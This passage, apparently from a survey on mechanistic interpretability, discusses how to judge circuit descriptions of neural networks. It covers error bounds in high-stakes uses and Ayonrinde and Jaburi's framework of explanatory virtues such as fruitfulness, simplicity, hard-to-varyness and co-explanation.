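The argument is weaker when mistakes can do serious harm. Engineers can use the ideal gas law safely because they know roughly when it becomes inaccurate, such as at high pressure. Li and colleagues make a similar comparison with instruments, which have stated tolerances and known conditions under which they may fail. Most circuit descriptions come with only an average score. Suppose a circuit predicts 99% of a medical model's answers, and every miss concerns children, who are 1% of the patients in the test data. The description is then wrong about every child, and readers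 couldn't tell this from the average.

A simplification used in such a setting needs either a bound on its error or an account of where the errors occur. The ten-fold description of the disturbed tent network has an error bound, but the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small does not.

Regions could in principle supply the missing account, because a border marks exactly where one formula replaces another. But Black and colleagues' experiments only partly supported using borders this way.

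### Combining several criteria

Faithfulness, brevity and predictive power can each favour a different description, so a reader may want to weigh them together. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, list explanatory virtues from four traditions in the philosophy of science. They treat two as requirements. An explanation must be falsifiable, meaning it makes testable predictions, and causal-mechanistic, meaning it traces the steps from cause to effect. A region list with one formula per region is falsifiable but not causal-mechanistic. The fuller version with a map for every layer is both, as is a circuit whose parts have definite roles.

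Three further virtues matter most in choosing between explanations that qualify.

- **Fruitfulness** is the probability that an explanation gives to data its makers had not seen. It differs from accuracy, which concerns the data they used. A complete region list is perfect on both, whereas the circuits that Rai and colleagues studied often lost much of their faithfulness on a new version of the task.
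- **Simplicity** can mean few entities, a short description or a short program that generates the description. For the network with $2^{100}$ regions, the list does extremely badly on the first two. On the third it does about as well as the weights that generate it.
- **Hard-to-varyness** means that no small edit would improve the explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define it as a local maximum of $\log \mathrm{Acc}(E) - k(E)$, where $\mathrm{Acc}(E)$ is the probability that explanation $E$ gives to the observed data and $k(E)$ is its complexity.

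If we measure complexity in bits, the last formula is the two-part code with its sign reversed, so it also depends on the description language.

The framework also has a measure of how well an explanation connects separate observations, called co-explanation:

$$\log \frac{P(x_1, \dots, x_n \mid E)}{P(x_1 \mid E)\cdots P(x_n \mid E)}.$$

Suppose an explanation implies that two outputs always agree but leaves open whether both are yes or both are no. Each output has probability ½ of being yes, and the pair "yes, yes" also has probability ½. The ratio of the pair's probability to the product of the separate probabilities is 2, so the explanation scores one bit for linking the outputs. An exact description gives every output a probability of 1, so the ratio is always 1 and the score is zero. For the network that adds up twenty distances, the measure cannot distinguish the circuit description,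 which uses one idea twenty times, from a list of a million unconnected entries.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi's framework includes ease of use under pragmatic utility, a kind of fruitfulness that depends on whether an explanation helps with some further task. A study like Baer and colleagues' could measure it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi judge that compact proofs take account of many of the framework's virtues, and that most current methods neglect simplicity and the ability to connect separate observations.

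The framework provides no way to weigh one virtue against another. Under it, the explanation with more virtues is preferable if all else is equal, but all else is never equal between a complete region list and a circuit. The list is more accurate and fruitful, the circuit is briefer, and how much weight each virtue deserves depends on what the reader wants to do with the description.
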